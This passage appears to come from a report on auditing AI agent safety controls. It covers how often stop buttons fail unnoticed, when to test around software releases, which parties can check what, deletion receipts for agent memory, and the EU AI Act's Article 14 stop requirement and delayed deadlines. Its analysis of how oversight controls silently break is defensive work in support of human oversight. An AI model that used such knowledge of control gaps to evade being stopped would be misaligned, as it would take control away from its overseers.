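A stop button may sit unused for weeks, so it can break without anyone noticing. Engineers face the same problem with emergency shut-off valves. Suppose a protection fails silently *r* times a year on average, and someone tests it every *T* years and repairs it at once if it has failed. A failure that begins at a random moment between two tests lasts for half the interval on average. The probability that the protection is broken when someone needs it is therefore about:

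**r × T / 2**

With one failure a year and monthly tests, this is 1 × (1/12) / 2, or about 4 per cent. Weekly tests would bring it down to about 1 per cent.

The formula assumes that failures are equally likely at any time, which is roughly true of a valve that slowly corrodes. Software usually breaks when someone changes it, so most failures happen on release days. Suppose a company releases a new version each month, and one release a year breaks the button. If a tester checks the button the day before each release, it stays broken for almost a month, or about 8 per cent of the year. If the tester checks the day after each release, it stays broken for one day, or about 0.3 per cent of the year. The formula gives 4 per cent in both cases because the tests are monthly in both.

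A bad release also breaks the button for everyone at once, so a second copy of the same agent is no backup. The best time to test is just before a release reaches users, but only the vendor can test then. Joshi's main set of recorded tests for Crewroom runs in about four minutes, so a developer could run something similar for every change. For permissions, Joshi recommends keeping a table of thousands of allow and refuse decisions and explaining every entry that a new version changes. Outsiders should test on the day a new version appears. They should also run some tests at fixed intervals, because a company can change the model or a setting on its servers without announcing a new version.

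### Who can check what

| Who | What they can check | What they are likely to miss |
|---|---|---|
| User | Processes and files on their own computer, their own accounts with outside services | Rare failures, and anything on the vendor's servers |
| Outside researcher | Many matched runs, across several products | Backups, internal logs and training data |
| Vendor | Its own servers, each release before it ships, failure rates in real use | Copies that other companies hold, and problems it has no wish to find |
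| Regulator | Internal records, where the law lets it demand them | Failures that nobody has reported |

Users can find the most obvious failures in an afternoon. For example, pressing a stop button three times is enough to discover that it never ends a running command. Most users can't detect a failure rate of 1 per cent, but a researcher can with a script.

Feng and colleagues recommend that policymakers work with national AI safety institutes and independent evaluators to build tests that check whether interface controls exist and work as expected. These bodies already work with developers to test some agents before release. Feng and colleagues advise regulating first the features that companies have little commercial reason to build, such as a display of whether an agent's sandbox is intact. They also warn that a display based on a poor measure could reassure users when the sandbox is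 broken.

### Deletion receipts

After a deletion, some systems issue a receipt listing what they removed. An auditor can compare that list with the places where a planted phrase turns up. But a receipt records only what the deletion program did, and the program may not cover every copy. If mem0 issued receipts, one could accurately list a memory as deleted while its text remained in the history table.

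Ameur and colleagues mention ForgetAgent, a system that deletes data from several layers of an agent's memory and issues receipts. They object that it relies on the storage being trustworthy after the deletion. Their own key scheme avoids this, but users still have to trust that the company destroyed the old secret.

A stronger receipt would include a check by a second program. After each edit to Gemma's memory, Ramesh ran a separate calculation from the remaining entries and compared the two results. On 32 test questions, the largest difference was less than one ten-thousandth of the limit Ramesh had set in advance. The system had therefore carried out the edit as specified, but an attacker could still sometimes detect that a deleted record had existed. The check also did not cover the visible transcript or copies in outside logs and databases.

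A receipt would be most useful if it also listed what the company had kept, such as "backup copy, expires 4 January". An auditor could then check on 5 January whether the copy was gone, if the company gave access.

### What EU law requires of a stop control

The EU's AI Act explicitly requires a way to stop high-risk AI systems, which include AI for certain sensitive purposes, such as recruitment, and AI in some regulated products. According to the European Commission's *Article 14*, the company that supplies such a system must enable the people assigned to oversee it to intervene or to interrupt it "through a 'stop' button or a similar procedure". The system must be able to "come to a halt in a safe state". The duty applies "as appropriate and proportionate", which leaves room for argument about what a given system needs.

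A button that changed only the display would not meet this requirement, because the system would keep running. Killing a program instantly might also fail to meet it, if that left a half-finished payment or a damaged file. A safe state is not always "off". One of the examples in a guide to Article 14 by Spain's AI supervision agency, AESIA (2025), is a smart insulin pump, whose user may still need insulin after someone stops the software.

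The article sets no time limit and does not mention helper agents, queued messages or commands already running, so an auditor would have to turn it into a testable claim, as with the label on a button. It also protects fewer people than its wording may suggest, because it covers the overseers an organisation appoints, and an ordinary coding or email assistant will usually not count as high-risk.

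The requirement for a stop control does not apply yet. White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act* (2026) explains that an amendment postponed the high-risk rules from 27 July 2026, when it took effect. The European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a briefing last updated in October 2026, gives the new dates as 2 December 2027 for the sensitive purposes and 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products. National authorities received their enforcement powers on 2 August 2026, according to Data Protection Report (2026), although in practice enforcement depends on each country having set up its authority. For now, they can enforce only the parts of the Act that already apply.

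Technical standards could supply the missing detail. A company that follows an official European standard for high-risk AI is presumed to comply with the part of the Act that the standard covers. The standards bodies missed deadlines in April and August 2025, and by October 2026 they had published only one of these standards, on quality management. AESIA's guide points to a draft on logging, transparency and human oversight, prEN 18229-1. Until the bodies finish it, companies have no official European standard for testing the halt that Article 14 requires.
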